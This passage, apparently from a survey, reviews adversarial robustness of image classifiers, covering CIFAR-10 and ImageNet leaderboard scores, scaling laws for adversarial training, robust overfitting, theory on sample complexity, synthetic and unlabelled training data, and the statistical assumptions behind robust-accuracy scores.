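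Papers can still inflate their scores by running less than the full suite. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and cut the attack steps from 100 to 40, and its scores were about half a point higher than RobustBench's. Its own comparisons are fair because it tested every network the same way, but a half-point lead over another paper's score may only reflect a difference in evaluation.

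Rankings also depend on ε. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε under L-infinity attacks, all ten of their ImageNet networks moved by at least two places in the ranking, so a network that ranks first at the standard ε may not rank first at another.

### Scores on CIFAR-10

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers instead of WideResNets, which had held the record for years.

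The rows up to 2023 are history. All scores are for ε = 8/255, except that the TRADES network used 0.031, or about 7.9/255.

| Year | What was new | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% | RobustBench |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% | RobustBench |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% | RobustBench |
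| 2020 | Extra data and a larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% | RobustBench |
| 2021 | Synthetic pictures in place of extra photographs | 88.50% | 64.58% | Croce and colleagues |
| 2021 | Extra data and better data augmentation | 92.23% | 66.56% | Croce and colleagues |
| 2023 | Better synthetic pictures and a modified network | 93.27% | 71.07% | Wu and colleagues |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic pictures | 93.68% | 73.71% | Bartoldson and colleagues |
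| 2024 | MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.28% | Bunzel |
| 2025 | A vision transformer | 95.76% | 74.97% | Wu and colleagues |

Extra data accounts for a large part of the rise. On the 2020 leaderboard, the same large network has 57.14% robust accuracy without extra data and 65.87% with it. Wu and colleagues found a larger effect. A transformer trained only on CIFAR-10 images kept 56.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD, while one trained on a mix of 90% synthetic images kept 73.8%. Extra data helps because robustness needs far more training images than ordinary accuracy does to carry over to new images.

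The highest CIFAR-10 score in Bunzel's survey is 75.28%, for a 2024 network of the same design and size as the best network from Bartoldson and colleagues. The survey's CIFAR-10 entries end in 2024, so it would not include any later record.

The best result for 2025 is 74.97%, from Wu and colleagues. That is 31 test pictures short of the 2024 record, too small a difference to separate the two networks with any confidence. Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack themselves and compared their score with an earlier record of 71.07%, which makes the gain look larger than it was.

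Their network is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and learns how they relate. It reached 72.17% robust accuracy after 2,000 epochs and needed 10,000 to reach 74.97%. Its clean accuracy is about two percentage points higher than that of either 2024 network, which may be the more useful advance.

### Scores on ImageNet

ImageNet scores are lower even though the usual radius, 4/255, is half as large. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on ten ImageNet networks. The one from *Fast is better than free* (2020) had 27.7% robust accuracy, and the better of two networks that Hadi Salman's group trained in the same year had 39.1%. The two best of the ten reached 53.8% and 53.9%, and the network that scored 53.8% dates from 2023.

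The last two scores differ by one picture out of 1,000, and each has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way. The true record is probably higher, because RobustBench lists other ImageNet networks. Bunzel counted 30 there, with an average robust accuracy of 46.69%.

### Will more computation solve CIFAR-10?

Bartoldson and colleagues asked why such a small dataset was still unsolved after years of work, and whether the networks were too small or had too little data. They trained WideResNets, a common type of image network, in more than 230 combinations of network and dataset.

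| What they varied | Smallest or worst | Largest or best |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the network (eight sizes) | 6 million parameters | 316 million parameters |
| Number of synthetic training pictures | 5 million | 100 million |
| Quality of those pictures (seven settings) | FID 35.54 | FID 1.65 |

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures picture quality, and a score of zero would be a perfect match with the real pictures. The networks saw almost every picture only once, so the results show how much each new picture contributed.

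They then fitted a formula, or scaling law, that predicts the test loss under attack. For perfect synthetic pictures it is

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. (The loss is that of TRADES, so it includes some clean loss.) Doubling the size of the network shrinks the first term by about 15%, and doubling the data does nearly the same to the second. The 0.48 remains however large N and D become.

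To turn loss into robust accuracy, they fitted a straight line to the results of their runs:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

A loss of 0.48 gives 0.898, the predicted plateau near 90%. Lower-quality synthetic images raise the constant. It is 0.56 for one of the best generators in the study, which has an FID of 1.76, and this puts the plateau at about 84%. The 90% figure therefore assumes better synthetic images than any the team had.

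The formula also implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. With the same training budget, a network of 79 million parameters reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the older network. The team's best network had 366 million parameters and reached 73.71%. It trained on 500 million samples, which came from 300 million distinct synthetic pictures, and the team also mixed in one real picture for every seven synthetic ones.

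Going much further by the same method looks infeasible. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human-level accuracy would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect data. They calculated that 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 would need about 3,000 years to do this. The estimate is nearly a billion times the computation used for their best network, which took a little over 10^21 operations.

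### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The scaling law is good evidence within the range of the experiments. It predicted the losses for two image generators that the team had left out of the fit, and networks designed using it beat the previous record.

The plateau is much less certain, because 74% is a long way from 90%. It depends on a single fitted constant, which is 0.48 in one of the same paper's formulas and 0.52 in another. With 0.52, the straight line puts the plateau at about 87%. Both formulas predict a limit below 100%, but they don't determine it to the nearest percentage point.

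The figure of 10^30 is even less reliable. The curve is almost flat near a plateau, so a small change in the target greatly changes the compute required. With the published constants and the best split between network size and data, 10^28 operations would give about 88.0% and 10^30 about 88.7%, so an error of less than one point in the target would change the estimate a hundredfold. It's safer to conclude that scaling up this method is impractical than to rely on the figure of 3,000 years.

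The law also describes only one family of networks and one way of training them, so a new method could follow a different curve. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend testing the law on transformers and other datasets, and they call for more efficient training methods. Wu and colleagues' transformer scored about a point higher than the best network from Bartoldson and colleagues, which is consistent with the same plateau but shows that a different design can do at least as well.

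### Attacked images that no longer fit their label

If an attack makes an image of a horse look like a dog, the image keeps its original label, "horse", and a network that answers "dog" counts as wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that such cases explained the plateau and ran a small study to check.

AutoAttack fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the research team labelled these altered pictures and said how confident they were, then did the same for the clean versions. GPT-4, a language model that accepts pictures, also labelled the altered ones.

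The team called an altered picture valid if at least two of the four judges gave it the original label, or if one judge did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 altered pictures were invalid. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most judges chose the same wrong label as the network, so the attack had apparently made the picture look like another class. The rest showed no clear object.

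The paper's estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label comes from a different calculation. If people would label the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The remaining 9.54% is human error, some of which has nothing to do with the attack. People averaged about 64% accuracy on the 2,629 pictures after the attack, which the paper reports as 25% lower than on the clean versions. If that means percentage points, people also mislabeled about 11% of the clean versions, which accounts for about 3 of the 9.5 points. The 727 invalid pictures are 7.3% of the test set, so 7% is probably a better estimate than 10%.

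Even the 90.46% figure is rough, because all three people belonged to the team testing the idea and the pictures came from attacks on a single network. It also doesn't measure how robust human vision is, since nobody tried to design alterations that would fool people in particular. Its closeness to the plateau of the scaling law is suggestive, but both numbers could easily be off by several points.

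The study does show that the copied label is sometimes wrong at 8/255, since a few clear examples are enough to establish this. Yang and colleagues found no conflicting labels among CIFAR-10's own pictures, but an attack can make a picture look like another class without bringing it close to any CIFAR-10 picture of that class.

The invalid pictures also explain only part of the network's errors. After the team removed them, the network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49% and the team's estimate for people rose to 96.46%, leaving a gap of 17 points. If anything, the 79.49% overstates the network's robustness, because the team looked for invalid pictures only among the network's failures.

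### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on new defences normally report the robust network's clean accuracy but often omit that of an ordinary network, which Bunzel supplied for comparison.

| Comparison | CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | ImageNet at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of robust models | 98 | 30 |
| Average clean accuracy of the robust models | 87.49% | 73.12% |
| Average gap to the best ordinary model | 12.01 points | 17.88 points |
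| Average gap to an ordinary model of similar design | 7.59 points | 8.52 points |
| Average gap to the best ordinary model, ten most robust only | 5.85 points | 13.06 points |

The gap to the best ordinary model reflects both adversarial training and the use of an older or weaker design. Comparing similar designs is fairer, although for many CIFAR-10 models Bunzel had to use a related network because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average CIFAR-10 gap was 7.92 points, so using substitutes changed the average little.

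Even this comparison may understate how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy. Many of the robust networks were trained on extra or synthetic images that the ordinary networks often didn't have, so some of the robust networks' clean accuracy comes from the additional data.

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 now lowers accuracy on clean pictures less than it used to. The network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.14% of clean pictures correctly, and the transformer of Wu and colleagues classifies 95.76%. That is better than the ordinary network on the 2020 leaderboard (94.78%) but almost four points below the best ordinary model (99.50%). The robust transformer makes about eight times as many mistakes on clean pictures as that model (4.24% against 0.50%).

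### When the robust model is the better choice

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose that a share p of the inputs comes from an attacker and the rest are clean. A model with clean accuracy a and robust accuracy r then has an overall accuracy of

(1 − p) × a + p × r

Let C be the clean accuracy that the robust model gives up and R the robust accuracy that it gains. The robust model is better if p × R is larger than (1 − p) × C, which means

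p > C / (C + R)

The 2020 leaderboard includes two networks with the same architecture (WideResNet-28-10). The ordinary one has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. The other, which combined adversarial training with extra unlabelled photographs, has 89.69% and 59.53%. So C, the loss in clean accuracy, is 5.09 points, and R, the gain in robust accuracy, is 59.53 points. The threshold is therefore 5.09 / 64.62, or 7.9%, and at that share of attacked inputs both networks get 87.3% of all inputs right. If attackers send fewer than about one input in 13, the ordinary network makes fewer mistakes overall.

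Without the extra photographs, the threshold would be higher. The TRADES network in the table, which is slightly larger and used no extra data, beats the same ordinary network only when more than about 16% of the inputs are attacks. For a more recent comparison, the threshold between the MeanSparse network and the best ordinary model is about 7%, if the ordinary model has no robust accuracy.

The formula counts every mistake equally. In a security system, a mistake that an attacker causes may do far more harm than an accidental one. If it does k times as much harm, the threshold becomes C / (C + k × R). With k = 10, the first pair's threshold falls from 7.9% to 0.85%.

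The calculation also assumes that every attack is as strong as AutoAttack and stays within 8/255, and that the attacker starts from a random sample of the test images. Weaker attacks favour the ordinary network, because it keeps some of its accuracy on the attacked inputs. If the attacks are weak enough, the ordinary network may be the better choice even if every input is an attack.

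## Why does robustness carry over poorly from training to test images?

Robustness can carry over poorly even when the training and test pictures come from the same source. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 against PGD until it resisted the attack on almost all of its training pictures. Its accuracy on attacked test pictures was 47%, about 50 points lower than on attacked training pictures. This difference is the robust generalisation gap. The gap on clean pictures was at most 13 points, since the network labelled about 87% of clean test pictures correctly. On MNIST the robust gap was small, with about 90% accuracy on attacked test digits.

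The CIFAR-10 network's robustness on training images didn't extend to new ones. The network was large enough to be robust on 50,000 images, since it became so in training. A failure of the i.i.d. assumption can't explain the gap either, because the dataset's makers split the training and test images at random.

Clean accuracy can be high even when robustness carries over poorly to test images, because adversarial examples may be extremely rare under the data distribution D. There may still be one in the L-infinity ball around almost every image, and labelling every point in that ball correctly may take more information than the training set contains.

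The gap also depends on ε. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-18 networks with values of ε from 0 to 8/255. The gap was already large at 2/255 and kept growing with ε.

### How many examples robustness needs

Schmidt and colleagues calculated the number of training examples for an artificial distribution that is simple enough to analyse. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a list x of d numbers:

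x = yθ + noise

Here θ is a list of d numbers that the learner doesn't know. The noise added to each number is independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. The two classes are therefore round clouds of points centred on θ and −θ. The L2 norm of θ is √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1, while σ may be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). In high dimensions, each number in a data point can be mostly noise, but a classifier can combine many of them.

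The paper proves three results, in which c, c₁ and c₂ are constants that don't depend on d:

- **Ordinary accuracy needs one example.** If ‖θ‖₂ = √d and σ ≤ c × d^(1/4), the linear classifier with weights w = yx has an error of at most 1%, with high probability.
- **Robust accuracy needs at most about √d examples.** Suppose that ‖θ‖₂ = √d, σ ≤ c₁ × d^(1/4) and ε lies between ¼ × d^(−1/4) and ¼. Take as weights the average of yᵢxᵢ over n independent examples. The robust error is then at most 1%, with high probability, if n ≥ c₂ × ε²√d. (For smaller ε, one example is enough.)
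- **No algorithm can manage with far fewer.** Suppose that the entries of θ are themselves independent draws from a standard normal distribution and that σ = c₁ × d^(1/4). If n ≤ c₂ × ε²√d / log d, the expected robust error is at least ½ × (1 − 1/d), whatever the learning algorithm.

With fewer training examples than the limit in the last result, no algorithm does much better than a classifier that always gives the same answer, which has a robust error of ½. For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly as √d, while ordinary accuracy still needs only one. All of this assumes that the training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution.

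### Why the requirements differ

The worst L-infinity attack lowers a linear classifier's margin by ε‖w‖₁. Weights learned from few examples contain noise in every entry. On a new clean example, this noise does little harm because it is unrelated to the noise in the example, so the products mostly cancel. The attacker prevents this cancellation by moving every input value against the sign of its weight, so the noisy part of each weight lowers the margin further.

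Suppose that d = 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, σ = 5 and ε = 0.25. Averaging n training examples then gives roughly these margins:

| Training examples | Average clean margin | Standard deviation of the margin | Fall under the worst attack | Average margin under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,550 | 10,170 | −170 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,350 | 5,380 | 4,620 |
| 25 | 10,000 | 710 | 2,920 | 7,080 |

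With one training example, the average clean margin is almost four standard deviations above zero, so the classifier misclassifies about one new example in 20,000. Under attack, it misclassifies about half. Training on four examples halves the noise in the weights, and the classifier then labels almost every attacked example correctly.

The noise in each weight has standard deviation σ/√n. This noise stays constant as d grows only if n grows in proportion to σ², and therefore to √d. In the example, three training examples are enough to bring the robust error below 1%. If d rises to 100 million and σ to 50, this classifier needs about 120 to get below 1%, although one is still enough for clean accuracy.

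Averaging is only one algorithm, so the lower bound needs a different argument. Schmidt and colleagues considered the best estimate of θ that anybody could form from the training examples, which is the average of yᵢxᵢ multiplied by n/(σ² + n). When n is small compared with σ², the entries of this estimate are small too. If none of them exceeds ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from every new positive example and add it to every new negative one. To anyone who knows only the training data, the two classes then have exactly the same distribution, and no classifier can tell them apart. (The log d in the bound appears because the largest of d random entries is larger than a typical one.)

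This simple attack makes the same change to every example of a class, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the classifier.

### What the theorem leaves open about real images

The theorem describes how the number of training examples required grows with d, but it gives no useful number for CIFAR-10. With ε = ¼ and the largest σ for which the paper proves that one example gives 1% ordinary error, the lower bound stays below one example until d is about 140 billion. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072. Better constants might lower that threshold, but the published ones don't show that CIFAR-10 has too few training images.

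The dimension d also means something different for photographs, because neighbouring pixels are strongly related, whereas each number in the model has independent noise. Copying every pixel into a block of four would quadruple d without making robust classification harder, because the classifier could average each block and recover the original problem.

Schmidt and colleagues acknowledged other reasons the bound might not apply to real images. Their noise may be much smaller relative to the differences between classes. The bound also averages over all possible θ, so an algorithm with suitable prior knowledge could do better on the cases that resemble real images. Convolutional networks already have some of this knowledge built in, because they detect the same small patterns everywhere in an image.

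The second artificial distribution shows how much the data matter. Each number is +1 or −1 and matches the sign for its class with a probability slightly above one half. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, and a linear classifier again needs on the order of √d examples (up to a logarithmic factor) to be robust at the radii where it can be. But a classifier that first rounds every number to +1 or −1 removes any change smaller than 1, so it needs only one example for robustness too. Adding a similar rounding layer to networks for MNIST sharply reduced the number of training images they needed, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

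The same caution applies to much of the theory. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 77 papers on how data affect robustness and found that most formal results rest on simple artificial distributions with unrealistic assumptions. Some papers also overstate the result. *Robust Alignment* (2026) infers that the gap in error grows as √d / log d, but that expression is a ratio of sample sizes, and an error rate can't exceed 100%.

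The better evidence for real images comes from experiments by Schmidt and colleagues, who trained networks on nested subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (a collection of house numbers with more than 600,000 training images) and kept the best result at each subset size. Reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

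### Robust overfitting

With a fixed training set, longer training can widen the gap. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 against 10-step PGD for 200 epochs. They divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

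| Dataset and ε | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end | Clean accuracy at the best point | Clean accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. On the three smaller datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell, so anyone tracking only clean accuracy would have kept training. The ImageNet result is less certain. Rice and colleagues continued training a network that another group had released, and its final scores varied widely from epoch to epoch.

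Catastrophic overfitting differs from robust overfitting in that it can be detected by running a stronger attack on the training images. In robust overfitting, the network becomes more robust on its training images, so the decline in robustness can be detected only on other images.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the network from the epoch with the best robust accuracy. Choosing that epoch on the test set would leak information about the test images, so Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and used those instead. A ResNet-18 chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the epoch that did best on the test set. This works because the held-out images come from the same distribution as the test images.

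Early stopping may also account for some of the early progress in the field, including part of TRADES's nine-point lead over the network of Mądry and colleagues on RobustBench. The published robust accuracy for TRADES, 56.6%, came from a run that was stopped early. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Using the same network design and attack as the TRADES paper, they reached 57.7% with plain PGD training by stopping at the best epoch.

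Most other remedies for overfitting did worse than early stopping. After full training of a ResNet-18, two kinds of penalty on large weights left robust accuracy at 44.8% and 47.0%, blanking out a patch of each training image gave 51.2%, and blending pairs of images gave 50.9%. Penalties strong enough to stop the overfitting also kept the network from learning enough. Only additional images, combined with early stopping, clearly beat early stopping alone, raising the best robust accuracy to 59.8%.

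### Explanations for robust overfitting

The classical statistical explanation, that the model has too many parameters, doesn't fit well. Rice and colleagues trained networks of many widths and saw robust overfitting in all of them, but wider networks were more robust on test images, both at their best epoch and at the end of training. Wang and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a strictly robust classifier may need a capacity that grows exponentially with d, even when the classes are well separated. A network could then be large enough to be robust on 50,000 images but still far too small to be robust on all images from D.

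*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is mild at ε = 2/255 and more severe at larger radii. It lists earlier explanations based on the losses of individual training pictures and on label noise (wrong labels in the training data), and adds its own analysis of the features a network uses for each class. Label noise would fit the dependence on ε, because an altered picture keeps its original label, which is more likely to be wrong when the attacker can change the picture more. A network that trains for long enough may memorise these wrong labels.

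Another line of theory looks at algorithmic stability, which is how little the loss changes when one training picture is replaced with another from D and the model is retrained. If the loss on the new picture hardly depends on whether it was in the training set, the average loss on training pictures must be close to the average loss on test pictures. The expected robust generalisation gap, measured in loss, is therefore no larger than the change from such a replacement.

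Adversarial training makes this change harder to limit. In ordinary training with a smooth loss, two networks with nearly equal parameters have nearly equal gradients on any picture, so two training runs that differ in one picture drift apart slowly. In adversarial training, the worst altered picture for one network may be different from the worst for the other. Their gradients can then differ by up to 2εK even if their parameters are almost identical, where K is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change with the picture. Each update may add a little of this difference. For convex losses and a constant step size, the bound of Wang and colleagues has the form

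gap ≤ 2ε × K × G × α × T + terms divided by n

where G is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the parameters, α is the step size, T is the number of updates and n is the number of training pictures. Setting ε to zero removes the first term. With an attacker, the bound grows with ε and with the length of training, and the first term isn't divided by n. *PRBench* (2025) counts earlier work by Xiao and colleagues, which introduced this kind of term in 2022, among the most notable theoretical contributions on robust overfitting.

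Wang and colleagues added the influence of the data. The remaining terms in their bound depend on how far the starting network is from the best one and how much the gradients vary across D. To test the data's influence, they altered both the training and test pictures of CIFAR-10 with methods designed to sabotage adversarial training. Several methods shrank the gap, even though the two sets still matched each other. However, a small gap does not guarantee robustness. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-100, stronger sabotage reduced both the gap and the robust test accuracy.

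The stability analysis does not yet explain what Rice and colleagues saw. It gives only an upper bound, which can grow while the gap itself stays small. Its smoothness assumptions exclude ReLU, a very common network component whose output has a kink at zero. The data-dependent results also cover only a single pass through the training set, whereas robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 began after about 100 passes. In *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025) proved that a similar bound grows with ε and the number of steps when many computers train together, but only for convex losses, which neural networks don't have.

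More recent theory suggests that fitting the training set perfectly need not be harmful. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer's robust training loss can approach zero while its robust test error stays small, provided that the signal in the data is strong enough compared with the noise and with ε. As in the Gaussian model, the outcome depends on the attack budget and on how clearly the data separate the classes.

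### Why unlabelled images help

Robustness needs more pictures, but they don't all need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used a method called self-training:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled pictures.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled pictures.
3. Run adversarial training on both sets together.

They proved that this closes the gap in the Gaussian model, so high robust accuracy needs no more labels than high clean accuracy. The example with d = 10,000 shows why. A classifier trained on one labelled example is wrong about once in 20,000 times. If it labels 24 more examples, those labels are almost certainly all correct, and the average over all 25 is as good as if a person had labelled them. The extra examples make the weights less noisy, as robustness requires.

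On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset and beat the previous best robust accuracy by more than 5 points. Their SVHN experiment separates the value of the images from that of the labels more clearly, because SVHN comes with an extra training set that they used once with its labels and once without. Without labels, the extra images raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, within a point of the gain with labels.

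### Synthetic images and the proxy bound

*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) tested whether samples from a proxy distribution, which is easier to sample from than D, could substitute for samples from D. The proxy samples came from generative models trained on the original datasets, and they significantly improved robustness on five datasets. Images from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images step by step, helped most.

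A short argument shows how robustness on the proxy carries over to real pictures. For a classifier f, let R(f, D) be the average distance from a picture drawn from D to the nearest picture that f labels wrongly. A picture's distance is zero if f already mislabels it. Let D′ be the proxy distribution, with the same share of each class as D. We pair each real picture x with a synthetic picture x′ of the same class so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. This smallest average, W(D, D′), is a version of the Wasserstein distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

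Suppose that the nearest mistake to x is 0.05 away and that x′ is 0.01 from x. That mistake is then at most 0.06 from x′. So the distance to the nearest mistake can be smaller for x than for x′ by at most the distance between the two pictures. Averaging over all pairs gives

R(f, D) ≥ R(f, D′) − W(D, D′)

In practice f trains on a finite sample of synthetic pictures, which adds another loss:

R(f, D) ≥ (R on the synthetic training pictures) − (generalisation gap on D′) − W(D, D′)

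Generating more images can shrink the generalisation gap on D′, but only a better generator reduces W(D, D′). This agrees with the scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues, in which lower-quality synthetic images raised the part of the loss that more data can't remove.

The bound is more useful for understanding than for calculation. It concerns the average distance to a mistake, which doesn't determine robust accuracy at 8/255, and W(D, D′) is very hard to estimate from samples. Two different pictures of frogs will usually differ by much more than 8/255 in at least one of their 3,072 numbers, so matching a few thousand real pictures with synthetic ones would give a distance far above ε, even for an excellent generator.

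*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* therefore measured closeness indirectly. It trained a discriminator, a classifier that tells real images from synthetic ones, and recorded how quickly the discriminator's success declined as larger changes to the images were allowed. If small changes confuse the discriminator, the real and synthetic distributions are close. This measure accurately predicted which generators would pass on the most robustness.

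### Training sets that are no longer i.i.d.

The training sets behind the best CIFAR-10 scores are no longer i.i.d. samples from the test distribution D. Most of the training pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues used, for example, were synthetic. Synthetic pictures aren't independent of one another, because they all depend on the pictures that trained the generator. If few of those showed frogs from above, the whole synthetic set may have too few as well. The test pictures are still independent draws from D, so the robust accuracy measured on them remains a fair estimate for D under the attack used.

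A generator trained only on CIFAR-10 has no information about D beyond those training pictures and the assumptions built into its design. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues covers every procedure that turns n examples into a classifier, including one that first trains a generator on them. In the Gaussian model, the bound therefore still applies when synthetic examples are added, but not when Carmon and colleagues' unlabelled pictures are added, because those are new observations. If synthetic pictures help on CIFAR-10, it is probably because the generator's design suits photographs, which is the kind of prior knowledge that Schmidt and colleagues thought might help.

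Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) provide some support for this reading in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. They trained classifiers on a diffusion model's pictures and also used its internal representations, the numbers it computes while processing a picture, as an additional training signal. This consistently improved robustness in experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the benefits of the representations and the synthetic pictures were complementary. So a generator can provide useful information about images that a classifier doesn't learn from the generator's pictures alone.

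## What does a robust-accuracy score assume about the test data?

A robust accuracy of 74% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures means that the attack failed on 7,400 of them. Researchers usually treat this average of worst-case results as an estimate for D, the distribution the pictures come from. If we draw a new picture at random from D and an attacker looks for the worst change of up to 8/255, the classifier should keep the right label about 74% of the time.

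The remaining 26% is the share of pictures on which the attack succeeds, not its chance of success on any given picture. When Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on a network with 62.82% robust accuracy, the standard deviation was 0.016 points, or one or two pictures out of 10,000. So nearly every picture is either vulnerable each time or resistant each time, and the attacker's success depends almost entirely on which starting picture is drawn.

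### How precise the score is

If the test pictures are independent draws from D, the 95% interval around a score s on N pictures is roughly

s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/N)

For s = 0.74, this gives an interval of ±0.9 points on 10,000 pictures and ±2.7 points on 1,000. RobustBench uses a fixed random subset of 5,000 pictures for ImageNet because attacking all 50,000 would take too long. The same score on that subset would have an interval of ±1.2 points.

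The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- **The test pictures come from D.** Otherwise the average over them estimates the robust accuracy for some other distribution.
- **They are independent.** This is what justifies dividing by N. If the 10,000 pictures were 500 bursts of 20 near-identical shots, they would count as about 500 pictures, and the interval would be ±3.8 points.
- **The classifier doesn't depend on them.** Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, call this arguably the core assumption of machine learning. It fails if the designers used the test pictures to choose the classifier.
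- **The attack finds every mistake there is.** Otherwise the upper end of the interval, 74.9%, is still a fair upper limit, but the lower end no longer means anything.

A comparison between two networks can be more precise than either network's score, because both are tested on the same pictures. Suppose one network scores 74% and another 75% on 10,000 pictures, and the attack fools exactly one of them on 600. Of those 600, the first network classifies 250 correctly and the second 350. The interval for the difference is then about ±0.5 points. With separate test sets of the same size it would be about ±1.2 points, too wide to tell the networks apart.

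### The same score as a worst case over distributions

Robust accuracy can also be described without an attacker who alters pictures one at a time. Imagine an opponent who replaces the whole distribution D with another one, D′, and then draws ordinary test pictures from it. The field that studies such opponents is distributionally robust optimisation. Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, proved that the two opponents are equally strong if D′ has to stay close enough to D:

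E over D of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] = max over D′ with W∞(D, D′) ≤ ε of E over D′ of [ L(θ, x, y) ]

W∞, the infinity-Wasserstein distance, is at most ε if we can turn D into D′ by moving each picture by no more than ε without changing its label. The Wasserstein distance in the earlier bound for synthetic pictures limited the average movement, whereas W∞ limits the largest.

Two one-pixel pictures show why the equality holds. Picture A has the value 0.30 and the label "dark", and picture B has the value 0.48 and the label "light". Each makes up half of D. The classifier outputs "dark" for values up to 0.35 and "light" above that, and ε is 0.1.

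The usual attacker can raise A to 0.40, where the classifier gets it wrong, but can lower B only to 0.38, where the classifier still gets it right. Robust accuracy is therefore 50%.

The opponent who chooses D′ must put half of the probability on "dark" pictures between 0.20 and 0.40 and the other half on "light" pictures between 0.38 and 0.58. Spreading either half over several values doesn't help, because an average of losses can't exceed the largest of them. So the opponent can't beat the usual attacker, but can match it by putting all of the dark half at 0.40 and all of the light half at 0.38. The same argument works for any number of pictures.

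The equality fails if the limit applies to the average movement instead. Moving A to 0.36 is a shift of 0.06, and moving B to 0.35 is a shift of 0.13, for an average of 0.095. Both pictures are then misclassified, so accuracy falls from 50% to zero with the same ε of 0.1. Staib and Jegelka showed that limits of this kind always give an opponent at least as strong as the usual one. In their MNIST experiments, however, ordinary multi-step adversarial training did best under a multi-step attack, ahead of training against the stronger opponent.

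The equality holds for the count of mistakes as well as for cross-entropy, but the two can rank networks in opposite orders. Suppose there are two classes, and one network gives the right label a probability of 50.1% on every picture, even under the worst attack. It makes no mistakes, and its loss is 0.691. Another network, under the worst attack, gives the right label 49.9% on 99 pictures out of 100 and nearly 100% on the last. Its robust accuracy is only 1%, yet its loss is lower, at 0.688. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that such reversals can occur under every version of the Wasserstein limit, and found them between pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks. A low worst-case loss on the test pictures therefore can't replace the count of mistakes.

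### Which changes in the data the score already covers

A robust accuracy of 74% thus covers one family of dataset shifts. If a new camera brightens every picture by 5/255, or adds faint noise that never exceeds 8/255, the classifier's ordinary accuracy on the new pictures should be at least about 74%, without anybody testing it. (This again supposes that the attack found all the mistakes.)

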